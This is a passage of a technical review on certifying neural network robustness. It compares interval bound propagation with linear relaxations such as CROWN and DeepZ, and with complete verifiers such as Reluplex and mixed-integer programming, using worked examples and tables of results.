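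The effect of the radius comes partly from training, because researchers commonly train a separate network for each test radius. In the grid experiment, for example, Jovanović and colleagues trained the fully connected interval network at radius 0.2 for the test at 0.1, and at radius 0.3 for the test at 0.3. The results therefore do not show how quickly CROWN would lose certificates on the same network as the test radius grew.

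The radius below which certificates carry over may differ between datasets, so the MNIST results don't establish a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. At radius 0.1, CROWN could reproduce up to 99% of the interval certificates on MNIST but at most 83% on Fashion-MNIST.

The evidence on architecture is weaker. At radius 0.1, CROWN certified almost the same share of images for the interval-trained networks from the two studies, 92.95% for one and 92.9% for the other. At radius 0.3, CROWN certified 34.74% for the four-layer network of Zhang and colleagues and 46.7% for the three-layer network of Jovanović and colleagues, and DeepZ certified 2.23% and 12.4%, respectively. Yet the four-layer network's interval score was 2.5 points higher. A network's interval score is thus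 a poor guide to its score under a linear relaxation. The extra layer may have contributed to the four-layer network's lower CROWN and DeepZ scores, but the two groups also trained their networks differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the layer's effect.

### The opposite direction

Networks trained with interval bounds stay certified under linear relaxations much better than networks trained with linear relaxations stay certified under interval bounds. At radius 0.1, switching from interval propagation to DeepZ lowers certified accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the interval-trained network, while the opposite switch lowers it by more than 80 points on the DeepZ-trained network. At radius 0.3, CROWN still certifies 46.7% of images for the interval-trained network, but interval propagation certifies none for the CROWN-trained network.

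Jovanović and colleagues conclude that training with a relaxation makes a network particularly suited to certification with that same relaxation. This describes most of the results, but the match is closer for some methods than for others. A DeepZ-trained network often does slightly better with CROWN than with DeepZ, whereas an interval verifier can certify almost nothing for some networks trained with DeepZ or CROWN. An interval score near zero is therefore only weak evidence against a network's robustness, unless the network was trained with interval bounds.

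### An earlier test with a semidefinite relaxation

The problem predates the interval experiments and also occurs in networks trained without interval bounds. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) cross-tested three MNIST networks at radius 0.1 on the same 1,000 random test images. The first was a two-layer network trained to keep a bound on its gradient small, the second was a two-layer network trained with the method now called CAP or DeepZ, and the third was a four-layer network trained on PGD attacks.

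They certified the networks with three methods. The first is a gradient bound, which puts an upper limit on how fast the scores can change anywhere in the input space and works only for two-layer networks. The second is a linear program that uses the Triangle relaxation. The third is their new semidefinite relaxation, which was not used to train any of the networks.

| Verifier | Gradient-trained | DeepZ-trained | PGD-trained |
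|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
| Linear program | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Correct under PGD attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |

The gradient bound did well on the gradient-trained network and almost completely failed on the DeepZ-trained one, while the linear program did the reverse. Part of the reason is that the linear program has to approximate every unstable neuron, meaning one that can switch between on and off. For a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons in the DeepZ-trained network are unstable, compared with 75% in the gradient-trained one.

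The semidefinite relaxation certified about 80% of images for all three networks. It even did slightly better than the linear program on the DeepZ-trained network. It starts from an exact description of a ReLU with input x and output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, and z(z − x) = 0.

The equation forces z to equal either 0 or x, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The products z² and zx make the problem hard to solve, so the method replaces every product of two variables with a new unknown and arranges these unknowns in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which is true of any matrix whose entries are actual products. The resulting problem is convex, and the matrix links neurons that the linear program handles separately.

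The paper illustrates this by bounding the sum of two neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), for inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. Interval bounds let each neuron reach 2, which gives an upper bound of 4. The linear program bounds the neurons by (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which sum to x1 + 2, so its upper bound is 3. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For a single ReLU, however, Raghunathan and colleagues show that the linear program can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation.

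The cross-test probably understates what the linear program can certify. On the four-layer network, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic to compute limits for the hidden neurons and gave the same limits to both methods. This made the comparison fair, but interval limits are often loose, and a linear method that computes its own might certify more than 0%. The semidefinite method needed the interval limits too, since it left more than 90% of images uncertified without its constraints on the hidden layers.

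The semidefinite relaxation also took longer to compute certificates, about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. The experiment shows that a network trained for one verifier can remain certifiable by another if the second is precise enough. But none of the three networks was trained with interval bounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the semidefinite relaxation would certify the inputs that interval bounds certify but CROWN and DeepZ do not.

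### Recent tests

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested interval-trained text classifiers with auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds. The classifiers, including a small Mamba model, process film reviews word by word and store information about earlier words in a fixed-size state. A certificate covers every way of replacing words with listed synonyms. The networks represent words as vectors, so for each word the verifier uses a box that contains the vectors for that word and its synonyms.

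The linear method was CROWN-IBP, which bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and the final scores with CROWN. It certified between 9% and 48% of reviews, depending on the architecture and the training run, while Xie and Alanwar's interval propagation certified between 38.5% and 59%. CROWN-IBP certified fewer reviews for every trained network. Interval bounds had also certified more than linear relaxations on images in 2019, with a different kind of network and a different set of permitted changes.

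This is weaker evidence against linear bounds than the image tests provide, because the two programs also computed intervals differently. Xie and Alanwar point out that the library's intervals for the hidden neurons were looser than their own, so some of the loss may come from the software. CROWN-IBP is also only one linear relaxation, which takes fairly little compute, and full CROWN can give very different results. On ordinarily trained LSTM and GRU networks, two older designs for reading sequences, Xie and Alanwar changed a single word 64 positions before the end of the text. Interval propagation and CROWN-IBP certified nothing, while CROWN certified a useful radius for every review tested, taking 160 to 181 seconds per bound.

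Xie and Alanwar's experiments also include a case in which intervals beat a tighter-seeming method, zonotopes (the shapes on which DeepZ is based), without any interval training. On one ordinarily trained network, zonotopes certified a median radius ten times as large as intervals did when the changed word was the last one before the answer, but only 1.1 times as large when it was 512 positions away. At that distance, the zonotope radius was more than 1% smaller than the interval radius for roughly half of the reviews or more, depending on the training run. Certified radii are larger for distant words because those words affect the answer less, and they suspect that the zonotopes' approximation errors grow with the radius.

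On images, *Veriphi* (2026) certifies interval-trained networks with CROWN and its more precise successors α-CROWN and β-CROWN. It reports 78% certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.08, well below the 93% that CROWN reached in both older studies at the larger radius of 0.1, so the radius cannot explain the difference. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.001, interval training gave almost no certificates, while PGD training gave 94%. Without interval scores for the same networks, we cannot tell whether interval training failed or the other verifiers missed certificates that interval propagation would find.

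## Why can a linear relaxation certify less than interval propagation?

CROWN and DeepZ can certify less than interval propagation because their linear lower bound on an unstable ReLU's output can be negative, while interval propagation keeps that bound at zero or above. On ordinarily trained networks, they gain more precision by cancelling shared terms than they lose this way. Interval training leaves little to cancel, so the negative lower bounds can make CROWN and DeepZ looser than interval propagation.

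### How CROWN and DeepZ compute a bound

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN. The method needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input z of every hidden neuron. For an unstable neuron, CROWN uses two lines:

upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: a·z, where a = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and a = 0 otherwise

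The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u, and no lower straight line would stay above the graph. The lower line can be a·z for any slope a between 0 and 1, since a·z is then never greater than ReLU(z). CROWN uses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. This area is a·l²/2 over negative z and (1 − a)·u²/2 over positive z, so a = 1 gives the smaller total when u exceeds |l|, and a = 0 when it doesn't.

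CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, the program replaces every output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of those neurons. These are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the program collects the terms and repeats the step, layer by layer, until only the network's input x is left. The margin is now at least w·x + c for some weights w and constant c. Over a box with centre x0 and radius ε, the smallest value of this expression is

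w·x0 + c − ε(|w1| + … + |wn|)

and CROWN certifies the image if this number is positive for every rival class.

Computing the limits l and u takes a separate pass for each hidden neuron, so the work for a network of m layers with n neurons each grows as m²n³. Convolutional networks quickly become too large for this. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that verifying one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network took more than 12 GB of memory. CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work by using intervals for the hidden neurons.

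DeepZ follows the same steps with a different lower line. It gives both lines the slope λ = u/(u − l), so they are parallel, and the lower one is λz. The network's final lower and upper bounds then have the same weights on the input and differ only in their constants. CROWN can adapt its lower line to each neuron, which usually helps. Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, a method equivalent to DeepZ, on pretrained fully connected networks, using 100 images per network. CROWN's average certified radius was 21% larger on MNIST and 26% larger on CIFAR-10, but took about twice as long to compute.

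### A neuron on which CROWN loses

Take one input x between −1 and 1, and let

z = 1.25x + 0.25 and y = ReLU(z) + 0.5.

If y is a margin, the network is robust, because y is never less than 0.5. Interval propagation proves this by showing that z lies between −1 and 1.5, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1.5, and y is at least 0.5.

CROWN starts from the same limits, l = −1 and u = 1.5. Since 1.5 exceeds 1, the rule picks the lower line z. Substituting back to the input gives y ≥ z + 0.5 = 1.25x + 0.75, which is −0.5 at x = −1, so CROWN cannot certify the property. DeepZ's slope is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and it also fails, though less badly:

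| Lower line | Used by | Area between line and ReLU | Proved lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intervals | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.6z | DeepZ | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| z | CROWN | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In this example, the relaxation with the smaller area gives the worse bound because area measures the error over the neuron's whole range, whereas a certificate depends on the worst point in the box. That point is x = −1, where the ReLU outputs 0 and CROWN's line is at −1.

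The same neuron shows why the radius matters so much. If x may vary by ε around 0, z is positive throughout the box up to ε = 0.2, and all the methods agree. Beyond that the neuron is unstable, and CROWN's bound is 0.75 − 1.25ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.6, while the interval bound stays at 0.5 however large the box becomes. In a deep network the error also spreads, because a spurious negative value in one layer widens the limits in the next, which makes more neurons unstable and pushes their lower lines down further.

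DeepZ's lower line drops below zero for every unstable neuron, while CROWN's does so only where u ≥ |l|. This may be why CROWN certified more images than DeepZ on all the interval-trained networks in the 2019 cross-test, although DeepZ does better on this neuron.

The bound also jumps when the weights change slightly. With a bias b in place of 0.25, CROWN proves y ≥ 0.5 when b is just below 0, because |l| is then larger than u and the lower line is 0. At b = 0 the rule switches to the line z, and the bound drops to −0.75. Jovanović and colleagues identify such jumps as an obstacle to training on CROWN's bounds.

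Intervals lose in the opposite situation, where neurons cancel, as in the earlier hBox example. Consider

y = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 2) + 0.5

with the two ReLUs as separate neurons. Each ReLU lies between 1 and 3, so intervals prove only y ≥ 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, while a linear relaxation cancels the terms and gives exactly 0.5.

Running both methods and accepting either proof would cover these two networks, but not a network that contains both structures:

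y = ReLU(1.25x + 0.25) + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 2) + 0.5

Interval propagation again gives a lower bound of −1.5 and CROWN gives −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5. A linear relaxation that uses the line 0 as the unstable neuron's lower bound gives 0.5. Changing that line is the better remedy here.

### Interval propagation as a special case of CROWN

Lyu and colleagues proved that CROWN becomes interval propagation if both lines for every neuron are horizontal, with the lower one at ReLU(l) and the upper one at ReLU(u). A horizontal line has slope 0, so after one step of backward substitution no term depends on the earlier layers. The remaining sum of constants, with ReLU(l) wherever the weight is positive and ReLU(u) wherever it is negative, is the interval calculation for that layer.

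A line is tighter than another if it is at least as close to the ReLU at every point between l and u. CROWN's upper line is always tighter than the horizontal line at u. The lower line z is not tighter than the horizontal line at 0, because it is closer for positive z but further away for negative z. CROWN with its usual rule is therefore not guaranteed to give bounds at least as tight as those from interval propagation. Lyu and colleagues restore this guarantee with their tight strategy, which keeps CROWN's upper line and always uses 0 as the lower line of an unstable neuron. They prove that with these lines both CROWN and CROWN-IBP dominate interval propagation, meaning that their bounds are never looser.

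The theorem guarantees that tighter lines never give looser bounds, provided that the bounds computed from the looser lines are at least as tight as the limits l and u used to draw the lines. This condition comes from *Fastened CROWN* (2019). It is needed because a line is only known to be tighter between l and u, and the substituted expressions can take values outside that range. When the condition holds, CROWN's bound is the exact optimum of a linear program whose constraints are the lines. Tighter lines leave fewer points that satisfy the constraints, and the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower. Horizontal lines meet the condition because CROWN then reproduces the interval limits.

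Lyu and colleagues tested the rules on a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, trained on interval bounds at radius 8.8/255 and verified at 8/255. They didn't run full CROWN, which exceeded the memory of their graphics card and took about half an hour per image on a processor. Instead they used CROWN-IBP and two methods based on linear bound propagation (LBP). LBP carries linear bounds forward one layer at a time, so it needs less memory than CROWN but is less tight with the same lines. CROWN-LBP uses LBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the last one. The verified errors were:

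| Method | CROWN's usual rule | Lower line always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% |

Interval propagation does not use either rule, so its error is the same in both columns. The paper reports a sample of 100 test images, but error rates on 100 images would be whole percentages. The error rates were probably computed on the full test set of 10,000, and the average bounds listed with them on the sample of 100.

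With the line fixed at 0, all three linear methods do slightly better than intervals, as the theorem requires. The weights and the radius are the same in both columns, so the whole difference between 85.66% and 70.01% comes from the choice of lower line. The error also builds up from layer to layer. Under the usual rule, the average lower bound on the margin was −12 for CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds only at the end, and about −246,000 for LBP, which uses them in every layer. With the line at 0, both averages were close to 2.1.

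On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Lyu and colleagues found that the usual rule gave tighter bounds than the zero line in most cases. The name "tight strategy" is therefore misleading outside the comparison with intervals.

### Dead neurons

Replacing intervals with CROWN-IBP and the zero line lowered the verified error by only 0.09 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to dead neurons, whose input stays negative over the whole box and whose output is therefore always 0. Intervals and linear relaxations both treat a dead neuron exactly, so a relaxation cannot improve on intervals there. Most neurons were dead in a network of the same design trained on interval bounds for radius 2/255, while more than 95% were unstable in an ordinarily trained network. Lyu and colleagues classified the neurons with interval limits, which are very loose on ordinary networks, so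 the true share of unstable neurons in the ordinarily trained network is probably lower.

Interval training produces dead neurons because the loss penalises wide intervals at the output, and a dead neuron passes on no width. The few unstable neurons that remain can still loosen the bounds a lot under the usual rule for placing lower lines. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network alone has more than 50,000 neurons, so if only 1% of them were unstable, several hundred lower lines could be badly placed.

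Lyu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the ReLUs in the interval-trained network with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. They left the weights unchanged and raised the slope step by step (*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*). The methods' bounds diverged as the slope grew, and at a slope of 0.01, LBP gave much tighter bounds than interval propagation. This supports the explanation, because the only change was that dead neurons began to produce nonzero outputs.

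A network trained with leaky ReLUs from the start shows the same effect in its certificates. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with a negative-side slope of 0.01 and interval training, the verified error was 52.02% with interval propagation and 47.26% with CROWN-LBP. The gain of almost five points is many times larger than the gain on the ordinary ReLU network at 8/255, although the different radius may explain part of that gap.

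Dead neurons also pass no gradient during training, and layers that output mostly zeros can represent less. Lyu and colleagues therefore designed an activation function called ParamRamp, which rises like a ReLU and then becomes flat, or nearly flat, above a learned threshold. This lets a neuron be insensitive to small changes while its output is positive. With interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best variant reduced the interval-verified error from 70.81% to 67.26%.

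### How training fits a network to intervals

Besides producing dead neurons, interval training adapts a network to its verifier by stopping the remaining neurons from cancelling one another. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect with propagation tightness, which compares the smallest box that contains all the network's outputs with the box that interval propagation computes.

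The definition is simplest for a network without activation functions, which just multiplies its input by the matrices W1 to WL in turn. For an input box of radius ε in every coordinate, the two boxes have the same centre and these half-widths:

smallest box: |WL ⋯ W1| ε

interval propagation: |WL| ⋯ |W1| ε

The bars again denote absolute values. Interval propagation takes them before the multiplication, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel as they can for the smallest box, where absolute values are taken afterwards. For each output, the tightness τ is the half-width of the smallest box divided by the half-width from interval propagation. It lies between 0 and 1, and intervals are exact if it is 1 for every output.

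In a ReLU network, an image turns some neurons on and others off. Small enough changes to the image leave this pattern fixed, so the network is linear around the image, and Mao, Müller and colleagues calculate τ from the weights of the active neurons alone. In the cancelling example above, the two active paths contribute x and −x. At ε = 1, the smallest box has half-width 0 and the interval box has half-width 2, so τ = 0. The example in which intervals beat CROWN has a single path, whose neuron is on at x = 0, so τ = 1.

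Local tightness is approximate once a box is large enough to make some neurons unstable. Mao, Müller and colleagues compared it with exact values from a mixed-integer solver on a small convolutional MNIST network trained at radius 0.05. The average relative error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius and 2.2% at twice that radius.

High tightness restricts the weights severely. In a two-layer linear network, τ is 1 only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If τ is 1 and the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall matrix are free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. This is a plausible reason why interval-trained networks classify fewer unchanged images correctly.

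Untrained networks are far from this state. With random Gaussian weights, the ratio of the expected half-widths for two linear layers is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2))

where d is the number of hidden neurons and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This falls in proportion to 1/√d and is about 0.056 for 500 neurons. It falls exponentially with the number of layers, and rescaling the starting weights does not help, because both boxes grow by the same factor. Mao, Müller and colleagues also prove for linear networks that, under conditions on how strongly the two boxes respond to the weights, reducing the part of the loss caused by the interval box does not reduce tightness.

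The measurements on ReLU networks agree with this. The next table shows results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network under five training methods. COLT trains without interval bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates intervals through a small part of the permitted box. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Correct on unchanged images, 2/255 |
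|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 | 81.2% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 | 78.4% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 | 78.2% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 75.6% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 | 63.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means that interval propagation computes a box about a thousand times too wide, even for tiny changes to the input. A linear relaxation that lets terms cancel can remove most of this excess. At a tightness of 0.977, the box is only about 2% too wide, so cancellation can barely narrow it, while CROWN's negative lower lines can still loosen the bounds. This explains why, in the cross-tests, interval propagation fails on networks trained without interval bounds, whose paths cancel, and why CROWN can fail on interval-trained networks.

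Judging by the figures, dead neurons also seem to be only part of the reason better lines gain so little on interval-trained networks. The calculation of τ excludes neurons that are off at the image, so a value near 1 means that the active neurons cancel very little too. In the leaky-ReLU test, the revived neurons probably brought cancellation back, because nothing in training would have aligned the signs of weights that had no effect.

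High tightness makes a network easy to certify with intervals, but a more precise verifier can certify a network without it. At 2/255, Mao, Müller and colleagues used the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB to certify 57.7% of images for the SABR network and 51.3% for the interval-trained one, although the SABR network's tightness was less than a quarter as high. They found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that training propagates, which is smaller in SABR than in interval training. Architecture also matters. With interval training at 2/255, the share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at a depth of seven layers but kept rising with width.

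### Keeping the better of two limits

A verifier that uses a linear relaxation can also run interval propagation, which takes little extra computation and keeps every interval certificate. It can also combine the two methods inside the network. For each hidden neuron, it computes one pair of limits with an interval step and another with a linear relaxation, then keeps the higher lower limit and the lower upper limit. Both pairs are valid, so the result is sound. If the verifier does the same for the margins, its bounds are never looser than those of interval propagation. The layer-by-layer argument that proved this for hBox applies here too.

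However, the combination need not improve on CROWN, because tighter limits can make CROWN's rule choose a worse line. In the network above that has both an unstable neuron and a cancelling pair, suppose the verifier's limits on z were −2 and 1.5. CROWN's rule would pick the line 0 and prove y ≥ 0.5. Tightening the lower limit to its true value of −1 makes the rule pick the line z, and the bound falls to −0.5. The interval bound of −1.5 is weaker still, so it doesn't help. A verifier that keeps the tighter limits but chooses the slope by a rule of thumb can therefore fail to prove something it could have proved with looser limits.

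### Optimising the slopes

Since every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a verifier can search for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed the method now called α-CROWN, which treats the slope of each unstable neuron as an adjustable number α. For a given set of slopes, CROWN produces a linear lower bound L(x, α) on the margin, and the method looks for

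max over α of (min over x in the box of L(x, α)).

The inner minimum has the closed form given earlier. For the outer maximum, the program computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes a step along it, and then sets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. The formula printed in the paper has a minimum over α, which would select the loosest bound. The program can stop at any time because the bound is valid at every step.

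In the example where CROWN lost to intervals, the bound on y is 0.5 − α, so the search moves from CROWN's slope of 1 down to 0 and recovers the interval result. Other cases need a slope in between. With the same z, consider

y = ReLU(z) − ½ReLU(z + 1) + 0.75.

The second neuron is always on, so y = ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.25, whose minimum is 0.25. A slope of 0 proves only that y ≥ −0.5, the same bound as interval propagation, and CROWN's slope of 1 proves only that y ≥ −0.25. DeepZ's slope of 0.6 succeeds, with a bound of 0.15, and a slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum. None of the fixed rules mentioned so far is best in both examples, but optimised slopes give the exact bound in both.

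With the neurons' limits held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the Triangle relaxation. Xu and colleagues show that α-CROWN, like β-CROWN, can improve on that bound by also tightening the limits of neurons in later layers. Treating those limits as variables in a linear program would make the problem non-linear. In one illustrated run, a linear program started with a much tighter bound than CROWN with rule-of-thumb slopes, but α-CROWN soon overtook it. Gradient steps on a graphics card can also be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) points out that this first version of α-CROWN uses the same slopes for all the intermediate limits and the final bound, so it cannot choose the best slopes for each one separately.

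Optimising the slopes guarantees a bound at least as good as the interval bound only under certain conditions. If the hidden neurons' limits come from interval propagation, the theorem of Lyu and colleagues shows that setting every slope to 0 achieves this, so the best slopes do too. But gradient search may stop before it finds them, especially if it starts from CROWN's rule and takes few steps, and its bound may then be worse than the interval bound. Evaluating the bound once with all slopes at 0, and keeping it if it is better, prevents this and takes one extra pass.

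Current tools rely mainly on optimised slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes α-CROWN in the form just discussed. Interval propagation first supplies the limits for each layer, and projected gradient steps then adjust the slopes. DeepPoly is the special case with no gradient steps and slopes of 0 or 1. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), α-CROWN is also the first stage of α,β-CROWN, before branch and bound. Splitting a neuron into on and off cases removes the cause of the error, because neither case needs an approximate lower line. A result that a paper labels "CROWN" may therefore come from the fixed rule, the zero line or optimised slopes, and these can differ far more on an interval-trained network than on an ordinary one.

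## Do complete verifiers confirm interval certificates, and what do they add?

A complete verifier that finishes will confirm an interval certificate if both programs are sound and check the same problem. On interval-trained networks, complete verifiers usually add few further certificates. In the main test, Gowal and colleagues found that a mixed-integer solver certified less than one percentage point more images than interval propagation in five of seven settings, and the largest gain was almost six points. Complete verifiers add far more on networks trained without interval bounds. They can also return counterexamples, which interval propagation cannot do.

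### What splitting adds

Complete verifiers gain their precision by splitting a problem into cases. A small network shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(x + 1) + 0.75, with x between −1 and 1.

Suppose y is a margin. The input x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1, and y = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.25. The true minimum is 0.25, at x = 0, so the network is robust.

Interval propagation proves only that y ≥ −0.25, and so does CROWN, whether its lower line for ReLU(x) has slope 0 or slope 1.

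Splitting at x = 0 removes the error. For x ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so y = −x/2 + 0.25 ≥ 0.25. For x ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs x, so y = x/2 + 0.25 ≥ 0.25. Bounding the ReLU below by a line with slope 0.5 gives the same result without a split, as in the similar example for optimised slopes.

Sometimes linear bounds can't prove that a margin is positive, whatever slope is chosen. For example, the margin 1.2 − max(x1, x2) has a true minimum of 0.2 on the unit square. If the maximum is computed as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), linear bounds show only that it is at most 1.5, so they prove only that the margin is at least −0.3. The error comes from the ReLU's upper line, which has no adjustable slope. Splitting the problem at x1 = x2 gives the exact bound of 0.2.

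### SMT solving

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To verify robustness, the user has it search for an input in the box at which some margin is zero or negative. Any such input is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a certificate.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues developed, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the neuron's input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The search goes as follows:

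1. All variables start at 0. The network's output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5.
2. ReLU(x) now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is inconsistent. The solver raises the input to 0.5.
3. This input has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
4. The input of ReLU(−x) has to equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

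All constraints now hold, so the solver has found an answer without splitting on any neuron. On harder problems, repairs can undo each other indefinitely. Reluplex therefore splits on any neuron it has repaired five times. If one case of the split leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries the other. *A Verification Framework For Convolution Neural Networks* (2026), which introduced *Conv-Reluplex*, still relies on the observation that many problems need no splitting.

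Interval arithmetic reduces the number of splits the solver needs. When the solver has limits for all but one variable in an equation, it can compute limits for the last one from the worst case of the sum, as interval propagation does. If these limits show that a neuron's input is always positive or always negative, the solver fixes the neuron as on or off. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the solver could fix all the others from the derived limits.

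The solver can derive more than ordinary interval propagation because it also uses the assumption that the margin is not positive. In the first example above, write f for the output of ReLU(x) and assume that y ≤ 0. Rearranging y = f − x/2 + 0.25 gives

x = 2f − 2y + 0.5.

Since f is at least 0 and y is at most 0, x must be at least 0.5. The neuron is therefore on, so f equals x and y = x/2 + 0.25 is at least 0.5. This contradicts the assumption that y is at most 0, so no counterexample exists. Interval arithmetic has proved the property without a split, although its forward pass gave a lower bound of only −0.25.

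Treating ReLUs as special constraints makes verification much faster. Katz and colleagues ran four general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple queries about their aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but now searches differently. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou's default procedure, DeepSoI, which adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. If the total reaches zero, the values describe a real run of the network and are therefore a counterexample. When the program has to split, it picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

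Before the search, Marabou also propagates bounds through all the constraints and replaces every ReLU it finds to be stable with a linear equation. It tightens the bounds again at each new search state, using DeepPoly by default. Interval propagation is one of six alternatives to DeepPoly.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one such variable, a, for each unstable neuron. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output f must satisfy

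f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ z − l(1 − a), and a = 0 or 1.

When a = 0, the constraints f ≥ 0 and f ≤ u·a force f to be 0. When a = 1, the constraints f ≥ z and f ≤ z − l(1 − a) force f to equal z. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The solver first lets each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program with the Triangle relaxation. If the resulting bound does not decide whether the network is robust, the solver picks one of these variables, solves the problem once with a = 0 and once with a = 1, and continues splitting in this way.

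For the network with true minimum 0.25, the first linear program gives the exact answer because it enforces both f ≥ 0 and f ≥ x, whereas CROWN can use only one lower line. For the margin 1.2 − max(x1, x2), the first linear program gives −0.3, but setting a to 0 and then to 1 gives 0.2 in both cases.

The encoding needs limits l and u for every neuron, but a stable neuron needs no variable a. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs for tighter limits only where the intervals don't show whether a neuron is stable. Intervals are already exact in the first layer because the pixels vary independently. Starting with intervals reduced the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds on a small convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.1.

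Tighter limits can speed up verification even for neurons that stay unstable. Some earlier encodings used a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of |l| and u. When Tjeng and colleagues used this symmetric range in their own program, the average time per image on the same network rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds.

### Branch and bound with linear relaxations

Mixed-integer solvers search by branch and bound, but they solve a linear program for each case. Verifiers such as β-CROWN replace the linear program with bound propagation, which runs well on graphics cards. The procedure has four steps:

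1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and form two cases, one in which its input is at least zero and one in which it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case.
3. Bound the margin in each case and discard the cases with a positive bound.
4. Split the remaining cases again. If none remain, the property holds.

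Bounds on the neurons' inputs also determine how large the search can become, because it can split only unstable neurons. MN-BaB uses the same scheme with multi-neuron relaxations.

After a split, plain CROWN fixes the neuron as on or off but ignores the limit this puts on the input. In the example with x between −1 and 1, the case x ≥ 0 gives y = x/2 + 0.25. CROWN minimises this expression over the whole box and returns −0.25 at x = −1, which is outside this case. For x < 0, it makes the same error at x = 1. No unstable neuron is left to split, so the search ends without a proof. *Beta-CROWN* notes that CROWN with branch and bound is incomplete for this reason.

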